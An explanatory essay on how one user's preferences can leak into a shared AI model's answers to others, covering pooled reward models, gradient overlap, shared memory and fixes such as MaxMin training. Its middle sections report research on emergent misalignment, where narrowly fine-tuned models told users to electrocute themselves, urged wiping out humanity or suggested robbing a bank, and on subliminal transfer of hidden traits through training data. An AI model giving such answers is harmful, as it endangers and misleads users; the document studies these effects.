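# Keeping users' preferences separate when one AI model serves many people

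## What it means for one user's preferences to reach another

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model (a network trained to produce text) that serves many people, and its developers train it partly on people's judgements of its answers. What the model learns from one person can therefore change the answers another person gets. Suppose a user who likes short replies rates hundreds of answers, always scoring the shorter ones higher, and the developer trains the model on her ratings. Another user, who has never rated an answer or asked for brevity, then asks how a mortgage works. He hopes for a patient explanation and gets two sentences. In a product with millions of users, a single rater would seldom have this much influence, and the preferences that spread are more likely to be those of a group.

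Both users are principals, meaning people or organisations on whose behalf the model acts. Anthropic's guidance for its model Claude lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users who talk to it. When Claude negotiates for someone, the other party is not a principal, though Anthropic wants Claude to give weight to that party's interests too.

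A preference is whatever makes one answer better than another for a given principal. People leave many of their preferences unstated. Anthropic gives the example of a user who probably wants code to stay in its current programming language but might never say so. The stranger likewise doesn't say how long the answer should be, so the model's training determines its length.

Shared capacity is whatever the model uses for more than one user: its parameters, the internal representations it computes from text, or stored records. The scope of a learned preference is the users and situations it applies to. "Keep it short" may apply to one woman, or to her only when she is reading on her phone. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces a class of failures between users to systems that keep a convention but lose the conditions under which it applied.

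### How a model takes on a preference

A neural network is a long calculation that takes in text as numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next word. Its adjustable numbers are called weights, and large models have billions of them. To train the network, a developer runs it on an example, measures how far the result is from the desired one (the loss), and calculates a slope for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Together, the slopes form the gradient. A gradient step then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss: new weight = old weight − step size × slope. The step leaves no record of whose example it was, and the model uses the same altered weights to answer the next user's question.

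Learning from human feedback usually has two phases, which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, set out. People first compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward model to give each answer a score r that accounts for their choices. The standard formula for the chance that a person prefers answer x to answer y is

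P(x over y) = exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y)))

so an answer that scores one point above its rival should win about 73% of the time. In the second phase the developer trains the assistant to produce answers that score highly. The formula has no term for who is choosing. A reward model of this kind is a pooled reward model: it gives an answer the same score whoever the user is.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains and adds to a network whose original weights are frozen. The common type, LoRA, multiplies two thin tables of weights and adds the product to a large table in the network. A 4,096 by 4,096 table holds about 16.8 million numbers, while two thin tables of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096 hold 65,536 in total. Their product is the same size as the large table, so it can adjust every entry, but not each one independently. A developer can train one adapter per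 user and load it when that user arrives.

A user code is a short list of learned numbers that represents one user's preferences inside a shared model. Poddar and colleagues keep a single reward model and give it a second input, z, which another network infers from a few of the user's own choices. The score becomes r(x, z), so the same two-sentence answer can score high for a user who prefers brief answers and low for another user. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the language model itself with eight numbers per user, while the private adapters in its comparison use 4.19 million. In *Latent Personal Memory* (Das, Amballa and colleagues, 2026), the code is a compact table of numbers that a shared network turns into extra input for a frozen model. A user code has meaning only through a shared network, which learned to interpret such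 codes from many people's data.

Shared memory is text or records that the system stores while serving one user and can read while serving another. It involves no training. Yang, Li and colleagues describe it as a write operation, which updates the store after each interaction, and a read operation, which fetches whatever looks relevant to the next request and adds it to the model's input. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all now keep memories across sessions. However, a memory that only its owner's sessions can read does not count as shared in this sense.

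### The definition

Cross-user contamination occurs when one user's preferences change the model's behaviour for another user in a way that does not fit the second user's own preferences. The definition depends on comparing the model's answers to user B with and without user A's data in the system, while everything else (B's question, B's history, the model and the settings) stays the same. Contamination has occurred if B's answers differ between the two cases and the difference is bad by B's own standards.

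Yang, Li and colleagues define contamination for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools. The agent answers user B's request twice, once with the shared memory from before user A's interaction and once with the memory from after it. A harmful difference between the answers is contamination if it is attributable to A's record. In their example, a user counting last year's patients tells the agent that "last year" means the past twelve months, which is sensible for her purpose, and the agent stores this. A later user asks for last year's count, meaning something else, and gets 2 when the right answer is 0. Nothing in the reply shows that the agent used the first user's definition. This differs from memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants a record to do damage, because the first user did nothing wrong.

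The same comparison works for a preference that training has put into the weights. S⁺ is replaced by a training set that includes A's ratings, and S by one that leaves them out. This takes far more computation because it requires two training runs. Models also vary their wording from run to run, so a single pair of answers proves little, and the test has to separate A's influence from chance.

"Bad by B's own standards" is easy to apply when a database contains the right count. For length, tone or format, there is no outside answer, so B has to judge. *PRISM-X* (2026) shows one way to ask. Each participant talked to four models, including one trained on everybody's pooled preferences and one with weights for that participant. Participants then ranked the models by preference and, separately, by how likely each was to know their tastes. Separating the questions makes sense because a user may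 dislike an answer without suspecting that someone else's taste influenced it. However, the study compares pooled with personal training and does not remove any one person's data, so it cannot show whether that person's preferences caused another user to get a worse answer.

Under this definition, the same change can be contamination for one user and a benefit to another. If a two-sentence answer suits the stranger with the mortgage question, he benefits from the terse user's ratings.

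### What it gets confused with

That last case is useful transfer, which means that something learned from one user improves the service to another by the other user's own standards. It is the reason for sharing anything between users. The steps for ordering a tea can be shared this way because they suit anyone, unlike the temperature one user prefers. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, built a memory for agents that pools procedures across users and keeps each user's preferences in a separate store. They tested it on recorded web-navigation tasks where the user's own history held nothing on the website. Agents with the pool got 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points more steps right than agents limited to their own user's experience. Hu and colleagues also ran a version that let agents see other users' preferences, labelled as belonging to someone else. One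 agent then ordered a milk tea hot because another user had once had it hot, although the recipient's record specified extra ice. Another booked a business-class seat to Seoul for a traveller who needed economy, after reading that somebody else preferred business class.

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) includes a control in which users share no preference structure, so there is nothing useful to transfer from one to another. The control tests whether a method that learns across users then does worse than one that learns each user separately, a harm that good results on similar users could not rule out.

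A deliberate compromise among principals also leaves somebody with less than they wanted. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study an agent that takes requests from several people at once. In one scenario, a chief executive orders a halt to new model development while an engineer asks the agent to continue it. In the paper's formulation, the agent should choose, from the actions that the access and authority rules permit, the action a with the largest weighted sum Σ wᵢUᵢ(a), where Uᵢ measures how well a serves principal i and wᵢ is a priority that someone outside the model has set. The engineer loses to a competing request under an explicit rule, whereas the stranger was alone in his conversation and a long answer for him would have taken nothing from the terse user.

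A developer could defend training on everybody's ratings as a compromise, with some justification when a trait has to be the same for all users. The defence is weak for length, because users never needed replies of the same length and nobody chose the priorities, which depend on who rated most. An operator's instruction is different because the operator is a principal. If a bank tells its assistant to keep replies short, that instruction applies only to the bank's own customers.

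A system can disclose private facts without contamination, as when B gets exactly the answer he wanted with A's home address attached. A stranger who gets clipped answers because another user prefers them, however, learns nothing he could tie to a particular person. The remedies differ too. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports experiments with synthetic users in which Mudgal and colleagues traced disclosure to retrieval from a common pool. Splitting the store by owner, filtering records by owner, and checking who owned the retrieved records each blocked that path. An ownership check would also stop another user's preference if it were stored as a record, but not if it were in the model's weights, where there is no record to check. The two problems overlap in what *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (2026) calls behavioral leakage, where an observer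 learns about someone from how a personalized system acts.

The last problem that can be confused with one user's preferences reaching another is overuse of a user's own history. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes over-personalization as the use of personal information where it feels unnecessary, distracting, sycophantic or intrusive. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the problem, found that models gave substantially more attention to retrieved memories than to the question, even after a correction for length. An assistant over-personalizes if it works B's vegetarianism into an answer about tax. It has applied a preference about meals outside its scope, but the preference is B's own, so removing A's data would not change the answer.

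### Where a system keeps preferences

One user's preferences can reach another user only through something they both use, so the route depends largely on where the system stores what it has learned.

| Place | What belongs to one user | What users share | How A's preference can reach B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Nothing | The whole network, or the whole pooled reward model | Any training step on A's feedback |
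| User code | A short list of numbers | The network that interprets the code | A's data trained that network, or the system infers a poor code for B |
| Private adapter | The adapter's weights | The frozen network underneath | Earlier training of the frozen network, or a developer merges adapters |
| Stored memory | Records that only B's sessions can read | The model, plus any common pool | A read from the pool returns A's record |

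Most designs combine several rows. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, argues for using prompts for immediate context and trained adapters for stable tastes. In Sui and colleagues' notation, the answer to user u depends on θ, the language model's weights; φ, the personalization machinery that everyone uses; Hᵤ, the user's history; and ωᵤ, the numbers fitted to that user alone. As long as the system never loads the wrong person's H or ω, user A can affect user B only through θ and φ. A swap test deliberately loads the wrong one to measure how the model's behaviour changes under another user's code, history or adapter. Sui and colleagues tried a version of this test on two tasks. Corrections inferred from a user's own history pointed in a helpful direction on that user's new questions, while corrections from a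 randomly chosen user's history did not.

Each user has a private eight-number code, but the system's answers depend mostly on φ, which was trained on other people's data. This seems to help on average, since the system outperformed its rivals on all 12 measures across six tasks. But some users can get worse answers even when the average improves, so the result does not rule out contamination.

Private adapters have a different weakness, which is that they act on everything their owners ask. Li (2026) measured the effect in *User as Engram*, using facts about users instead of preferences. On a model with 1.22 billion weights, adapters trained on facts about 20 synthetic users more than tripled the average loss on unrelated text. Li works at a company, Pine AI, and proposes a competing design, a memory table that the network reads only when certain words occur. The damage affects the adapter's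 owner, so it is not contamination between users. But if a developer merges two people's adapters into one set of weights, each person's changes also act on the other's questions.

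## How training on one person's feedback changes answers to another

Training a shared model on user A's feedback changes weights that also produce user B's answers. For a small training step, how much B's answers change depends on how much the two users' gradients overlap.

### The overlap between two gradients

A very simple reward model might compute a score s that predicts how strongly a user will prefer a short answer to a long one. The model describes each request as a list of features x, multiplies each feature by a weight, and adds the products. This sum is the inner product of the weights w and the features x, written s = w·x. When one weight changes, the score changes at a rate equal to the matching feature, so the gradient of the score with respect to w is x.

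Now A picks the short answer, and training raises A's score with a step of size η:

new w = w + η x_A

B's score was w·x_B. It is now (w + η x_A)·x_B, so it has changed by

η (x_A·x_B)

which is the step size times the inner product of the two gradients. (In real preference training, η also includes a factor that shrinks as the model gets better at predicting A's choices.)

Suppose A's features are (1, 0) and B's are (0.8, 0.6). The inner product of A's features with themselves is 1, and with B's it is 0.8, so B's score moves 80% as far as A's. With η = 0.5 and both scores starting at zero, A's score rises to 0.5 and B's to 0.4. The choice formula given earlier then gives a 62% chance that A prefers the short answer and a 60% chance that B does. Further training on A alone keeps the same ratio, so even if B never rates anything, B's score reaches 2.4 (a 92% chance) when A's reaches 3 (95%).

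Whether this helps or harms B depends on what he wants. One way to account for this is to use the gradients of the losses, since B's loss falls when the model moves towards his preference. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) defines transfer between two training examples as a positive inner product of their gradients, which means that learning one helps with the other, and interference as a negative inner product, which means that it hurts. The calculation above is exact for a weighted sum but approximate for a neural network, where *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) gives the error as a term that grows with the square of the step size. The gradients also change over thousands of steps.

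B's score stays the same only if the inner product is zero, meaning the two gradients are orthogonal (at right angles). *Distal Interference* (2024) shows that if a model's gradients at two distant inputs are orthogonal, the model can be trained on one without changing its output for the other. The paper leaves open how large a model with this property would have to be.

If B rates answers too, the model can fit both users. Weights of (1, −3) give A a score of 1 and B a score of −1, so A gets short answers and B gets long ones. A third user, C, has features (0.6, 0.8) and hasn't rated any answers. C's score is −1.8, so the model now predicts a stronger preference for long answers for C than for B, the only user who asked for them.

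### Telling the model who is asking

A natural fix is to add a feature that marks each user. Give A's list an extra entry of size t that is zero for everyone else, and do the same for B:

A = (1, 0, t, 0) and B = (0.8, 0.6, 0, t)

The inner product of A's and B's lists is still 0.8, because neither person's identity feature appears in the other's list. The inner product of A's list with itself is now 1 + t². B therefore moves 0.8/(1 + t²) times as far as A, which is 0.4 at t = 1 and 0.08 at t = 3. The ratio falls as t grows but never reaches zero.

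The identity feature makes A's score move faster, so training can satisfy A with a smaller total change to the shared weights. Each step of size η still moves B's score by 0.8η. One drawback is that if B would have welcomed what the model learned from A, then at t = 3 he gets 8% of it instead of 80%.

### More features than dimensions

Some features overlap because a network represents more of them than it can keep fully separate. A network layer describes its input with a list of numbers, and if the list has 4,096 entries, at most 4,096 directions can all be at right angles to one another. Networks represent far more features than that by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in small artificial networks, where the feature directions formed regular shapes such as pentagons. When five features form a pentagon in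 two dimensions, a change along one feature moves each of its two neighbours 31% as far, and moves the other two 81% as far in the opposite direction. The overlap matters less if features are rarely active at the same time, and the small networks represented more features as those features became rarer.

A large enough crowd of small overlaps can still drown out an individual. Suppose that a system stores the preferences of a million users in one matrix with 4,096 columns. Each user i gets a key kᵢ, a random list of 4,096 numbers scaled to length 1, and a preference vᵢ, which is +1 for short answers and −1 for long ones. The system multiplies every key by its owner's preference and adds the results into a single row, m. (Other traits would need other rows.) To look up user j, it takes the inner product of m with j's key:

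kⱼ·m = vⱼ + Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·kⱼ), summed over every other user i

The first term is j's own preference, and the rest is interference. Two random keys typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 1/64. The overlaps are as often negative as positive, so they partly cancel, and their sum grows with the square root of the number of users. For a million users, the interference is about 1,000/64, or 15.6 times j's own signal, and the system would guess j's preference correctly about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. With 1,000 users, the interference would be about half the size of the signal, and the guess would be right about 98% of the time.

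No real network works quite like this. One difference is that a real network's keys aren't random, because it computes its representations from text and similar requests get similar representations. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, where features share dimensions because they are related in the data. In its example, five features occupy three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors share one part of the space, heads and tails share another, and the two groups don't interfere with each other. Structural overlaps are more worrying for B than random ones because they don't cancel out. If 1,000 users each overlap with B by 0.1 and all of them like short answers, together they raise his score by 100. With random keys, his score would move by only about 0.5 in either direction.

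The single matrix is also unrealistic. A language model spreads what it learns over many layers, and the steps between them can suppress weak signals. Training also corrects errors, whereas my imaginary system only adds to its matrix. So 15.6 isn't an estimate of the interference in any product.

 

### Narrow training with broad effects

The clearest evidence that such spreading happens in large models is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned (trained further) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the resulting model told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity, in reply to prompts unrelated to programming. *Emergent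 Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, so the model had apparently learned from the intent behind the code as well as from the code itself.

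Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to eight kinds of bad advice, including advice on health, law and car maintenance. A model trained to give wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Training on correct advice in the same fields had no such effect. Their reinforcement learning experiments are closer to user feedback, because the model received only a score for each answer. A grader that rewarded wrong answers in one field still made OpenAI's o3-mini misaligned in others, so even this limited feedback can evidently be enough to produce a broad change.

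Later work has mostly confirmed the effect in open models, though its size varies widely. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to 26.8% of unrelated prompts after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after financial advice and 27.3% after sports advice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised the rate from zero to 40.7%. Insecure code had a much weaker effect when Nadaf used it to train an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of that model's answers to the eight selected questions were misaligned, depending on the run.

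Some of this variation comes from measurement, since the rate depends on the questions, the model that judges the answers, and the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned. Domingues and colleagues tried to standardise the measurement with 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers, and these controls hardly changed. Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ widely in which behaviours had got worse, so an average may not show how answers to a particular kind of request have changed.

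### Directions for a character

One explanation for why training on bad code leads to bad advice about money is that the model already has internal directions that correspond to kinds of character, or personas, and narrow training pushes it along one of them. Wang and colleagues looked for such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal numbers into separate features. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the harmful training and tested the effect of strengthening each one. Ten had a strong effect on misalignment, and the strongest was one they called the toxic persona. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the behaviour. Training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to restore the model trained on insecure code.

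OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that other features weaken during the harmful training, and that strengthening some of these can realign a misaligned model. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports comparable features in four open models, and steering with them produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

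Nadaf measured the inner product from the derivation above directly, in an open model with 14 billion weights. For a set of unrelated questions, he took the gradient of the model's lean towards a misaligned answer over an aligned one. He then calculated its inner product with the first training step on insecure code. Although this calculation is strictly valid only for one small step, it predicted fairly well which questions' answers would move most over the next 375 steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80.

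Most of the overlap, however, had nothing to do with insecure code. The difference in overlap between the insecure code and its classroom version was only about 7% of the overlap they shared, and a first training step on ordinary chat overlapped with the misaligned lean even more. A random direction overlapped thousands of times less than any step based on real text. This makes the random keys in the million-user example hard to trust, because quite different kinds of training data push a real network in partly the same direction. The measured lean also did not fully carry over to behaviour. In freely written answers, the models trained on insecure code were no more misaligned than those trained on the classroom version.

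Nadaf also removed the persona directions from the model's internal state throughout training on bad advice. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so the experiment did not show that a model could learn the task without becoming misaligned elsewhere. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent the broader misalignment without preventing the learning by using different training schedules. They found no strong case of a model that learned the task as well while staying better aligned elsewhere.

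These findings are weak evidence that a preference for short answers spreads in the same way, because researchers built these datasets to contain an obvious fault, and ordinary human writing seems to have a weaker effect. Vetter and colleagues found that human-written documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause misalignment, but artificial question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did.

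### Preferences that pass through numbers

Training data can also pass on a preference that someone reading the data could not detect, unlike the problems in the cases so far. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. After filtering out anything that referred to the animal, they trained a "student" on the lists. The student started as a copy of the same model and never saw the instruction, but it often came to favour the teacher's animal.

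Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 number lists per dataset and asked each student 50 questions 100 times. In one version, the share of Qwen's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when they used the most favourable LoRA adapter size and the same system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) in training and testing. The share was 12.9% when they left out the system prompt at test time. The effect also weakened with much smaller or larger adapters and vanished when they trained all the weights, which is why they call it an artifact of LoRA.

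*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible mechanism. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal state in a roughly constant direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same weights can imitate those numbers by learning the same shift, and it then acquires the love of cats too. Undoing the shift in trained students removed more than half of the effect. In a model with different weights, the same numbers may not correspond to the same shift, which would explain why the trait rarely passes between different models.

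A preference can pass between different models, though it rarely does. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small student models and counted those that favoured the teacher's favoured animal more than any untreated control did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students passed this test, and the median rise among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, 19% passed and the median rise was 0.8 points. The effect also appeared when Tang and colleagues trained all the weights, so it can't be purely a LoRA artifact. Their models were far smaller than Nief's, though, which may account for some of the disagreement.

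The shared starting point is a concern for anyone serving many users from one model, because all of the users' training begins from the same weights. A product that opens every conversation with the same system prompt would also supply the matching context that Nief and colleagues found so important. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often picked up traits related to the teacher's, as well as the trait itself.

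Still, a favourite animal is very different from a preference about answers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the teacher models in the preference studies always liked the concept being tested, so a student model that keeps mentioning owls may have picked up the concept without the liking. None of the experiments on emergent misalignment or subliminal learning tested real users' preferences. The closest example from a deployed product is ChatGPT's Nerdy personality, whose habits also appeared in answers to other users.

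### When preferences get mixed up with facts

A user's preferences can also make a model's factual answers less accurate. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave three open models long chat histories, then asked factual questions on similar topics whose answers were not in the histories. Across four ways of supplying the history, the models answered between 8.8% and 40.4% of these questions correctly, and they did worse as the prompt included more history.

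Sun and colleagues attribute factual errors in personalized answers to entanglement. They argue that the history shifts the model's internal state partly along the direction that encodes the fact, so personalizing the answer also disturbs the fact. As evidence, they show that false answers came with a larger internal shift than true ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they count an answer as a personalization error only if the model was right without the history. Every counted error therefore involves a change in the answer's wording, which would by itself change the internal state. At least one of the prompts also included an instruction to answer from the chat history, which could explain some of the errors.

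Sun and colleagues' repair provides better evidence. Their system looked for signs that the user's history was distorting a fact, then removed the shift. For one Llama model, this raised factual accuracy from 17.2% to 75.2%, while accuracy on questions about the user fell only from 47.2% to 46.4%. The shift therefore seems to cause many of the errors, although the repair works largely by switching personalization off when it isn't wanted. Sun and colleagues studied only a user's own history, placed in the prompt. If training wrote one user's preferences into shared weights, the same kind of entanglement could make factual answers less accurate for everyone, but they did not test this.

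### Removing the overlap from each step

A step along A's gradient changes B's score because part of that gradient points along B's. A developer could subtract that part before taking the step. Researchers developed this method, called gradient projection, for continual learning, where a network learns tasks one after another and tends to forget the earlier ones. With the original features, A's gradient is (1, 0) and the part along B's is 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6), or (0.64, 0.48). Subtracting it leaves (0.36, −0.48), which has an inner product of zero with B's gradient, so B's score does not change. A's score now rises by only 0.36 for each unit of step size, compared with 1 before.

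*Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) applies the idea to each layer of a network. The method records the directions that an earlier task's data occupies and keeps later updates at right angles to them, so the old data still produces the same output. A threshold sets how strictly the method protects those directions. In an image classification experiment, a stricter setting reduced interference and improved accuracy.

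However, later users can't use any protected direction, so in 4,096 dimensions, 4,096 users with independent gradients would leave nothing for the next. Projection also blocks useful transfer, because it removes the overlap between users who agree as well as between those who don't. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) makes both criticisms and proposes a gate that shares directions where two tasks agree and separates them where they conflict. The guarantee is also only as accurate as the small-step approximation, and it covers only stored directions.

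Choosing those directions is hard. When Nadaf projected the persona directions out of the weight gradient, the model gave misaligned answers 26.6% of the time, against 26.7% without the projection, even though removing the same directions from the model's internal state had eliminated the behaviour. Users pose a more basic difficulty, because the developer needs a gradient from B's own feedback to protect B or to tell whether he agrees with A. The stranger with the mortgage question has never given any feedback.

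## One reward model fitted to everyone's choices

When two users compare the same two answers to the same question, and nothing in the model's input identifies who is choosing, their gradients lie along the same line. If the users choose differently, the gradients point in opposite directions. A pooled reward model's input never identifies the user, so its scores have to fall between the users' conflicting preferences.

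### Fitting the scores

Statisticians call the choice formula given earlier the Bradley–Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Only the gap between the two scores matters. If the short answer scores d points more than the long one, the predicted chance that a user picks it is

σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The loss for one comparison is −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave the answer the user chose. The loss is 0.11 if p was 90% and 2.30 if p was 10%, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss.

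Suppose that 70% of users prefer short answers, 30% prefer long ones, and everyone picks their favourite 90% of the time. If all of them rate equally often, the short answer wins

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

of the comparisons. The average loss is then −0.66 log σ(d) − 0.34 log σ(−d), and its slope is σ(d) − 0.66. The slope reaches zero when σ(d) = 0.66, which gives a gap of d = log(0.66/0.34) = 0.66. (The two 0.66s are a coincidence.) If the developer had trained a separate reward model for each group, the gap would have been log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for the majority and −2.20 for the minority. So the pooled model serves the majority with a weakened reward and the minority with a reward of the wrong sign.

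More data won't fix this, because 66% is the correct figure for the crowd as a whole. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves the general result that the best-fitting pooled model predicts the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data.

The second phase of training can make the error much larger. Developers usually penalise the assistant for moving away from its starting behaviour, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), up to a common factor. If the assistant starts out giving short and long answers equally often, it ends up giving short answers 66% of the time with β = 1 and 99.9% of the time with β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, the majority loses almost nothing from the weakened reward, but the minority almost never gets a long answer.

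The average weights each group by its share of the comparisons, which may differ from its share of the users. If the 30% of users who like long answers each rated three times as many pairs as each user who likes short ones, they would supply 56% of the data and the pooled reward would favour long answers. When a company trains on live ratings from its product, as OpenAI did for a GPT-4o update in 2025, the people who rate most often get the most weight.

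### Pooling as a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. They prove that, with hidden context, a reward model trained with Bradley–Terry ranks answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating another from the same set. The name comes from a voting rule in which each candidate earns a point for every rival a voter ranks lower.

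The proof uses the slope of the loss with respect to each answer's score. Ignoring a small correction term, that slope is zero only when the answer's total predicted wins against all its rivals equal its actual wins. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual wins. The result assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

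With only two answers, the Borda winner is whichever wins more comparisons, even if its average benefit is far lower than the other's. Suppose 60% of users gain 1 unit of benefit from answer A and nothing from B, while the other 40% gain 10 units from B and nothing from A. If everyone picks the answer that benefits them, A wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher score, but its average benefit is 0.6, compared with 4 for B. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures such losses as the best achievable average benefit divided by the average that training achieves. In this example, the ratio would be 6.7.

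No one could have detected the loss from the ratings alone. The 40% would have made the same choices if B had been worth only 0.1 to them, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons. The problem is milder with real raters, because people who barely care tend to choose less consistently. If the 60% picked A only 60% of the time and the 40% picked B 90% of the time, B would win 60% of comparisons. However, nobody can choose B more than 100% of the time, so consistency cannot distinguish a strong preference from an overwhelming one.

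Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot for college applicants. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. Most users benefit slightly, but low-income students lose information they need to work out how to afford college. Maximising average benefit would avoid this, but it can cater to whichever users have the most extreme preferences.

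Pooling does rank answers by average benefit if one further condition holds. Roughly, each person's departures from the average must behave like random noise, drawn independently and from the same distribution for every answer. A lasting preference for short answers breaks this condition because it makes a person favour all of them, so that person's departures are not independent across answers.

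With more than two answers, the winner can also depend on which other answers the raters saw. Suppose 60% of users rank a short answer first, then a medium one, then a long one. The other 40% rank medium first, then long, then short. If raters compared only the short and medium answers, the short one would win 60% of the time. But everybody prefers medium to long, so across all pairs the medium answer wins 70% of its comparisons and the short one wins 60%. Adding the long answer, which nobody ranks first, therefore changes the answer the assistant learns to give from short to medium.

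Raters can exploit this by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% pretended to prefer long answers to medium ones, the medium answer would win only 40% of its comparisons and the short one would win overall. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive to misreport, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove it, with random dictatorship as its main example. This rule follows one randomly chosen person's preferences, so nobody gains by lying, but it ignores everyone else's preferences.

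### Training for the worst-served group

Chakraborty and colleagues tested how pooling affects a minority by having GPT-4 play the raters in two groups with different tastes. When the groups were the same size, a reward model trained on both groups' choices predicted the second group's choices correctly 70.4% of the time. This fell to 48.8% when the first group was twice as large, and to 42%, worse than chance, when it was ten times as large. Accuracy for the first group stayed at about 72%.

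Their alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, trains the assistant for whichever group it currently serves worst. The developer first has to find the groups, which requires knowing which ratings came from the same person. The method starts with several reward models and assigns each person to the one that best predicts their choices. It then retrains each reward model on the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. In the GPT-4 simulations, everyone was in the right group after four rounds. At each step of the assistant's training, the method calculates each group's average reward and trains for the group with the lowest.

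The assistant trained with MaxMin beat the untrained starting model in 55.6% to 60% of comparisons judged by the minority's tastes, depending on the pair of groups. Assistants trained on pooled data with a ten-to-one split won only 45% to 46%. But MaxMin's reward models seem to have come from evenly split data, so it is fairer to compare it with pooled training on an even split, where its advantage shrinks to 2 to 8 percentage points. The test had only 50 prompts, with GPT-4 as judge, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

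MaxMin also produces one assistant for everybody. In the 70/30 example, where the two groups want opposite things, it would give short and long answers equally often. The minority would do much better than under pooling, but half of each group's answers would be the wrong length. Comparing the groups' rewards also requires a common zero, which Bradley–Terry doesn't supply. Adding 5 points to every score in one group's reward model changes none of its predictions but makes that group look better served.

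### Sharing part of the reward model

A separate reward model for a small group has little data to learn from. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, adapted an experiment on film reviews from Chakraborty and colleagues and found that MaxMin needed a minority share of about 20% before the two groups came close to parity. They propose letting the groups share part of the reward model. A frozen network turns each answer into a list of features, a shared layer reduces these to a few traits, and each group has its own output that weighs the traits. In symbols, group u's reward weights are

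θᵤ = B wᵤ

where B is the shared layer, learned from everybody's ratings, and wᵤ is a short list of the group's own weights. One trait might correspond to brevity and another to cheerfulness.

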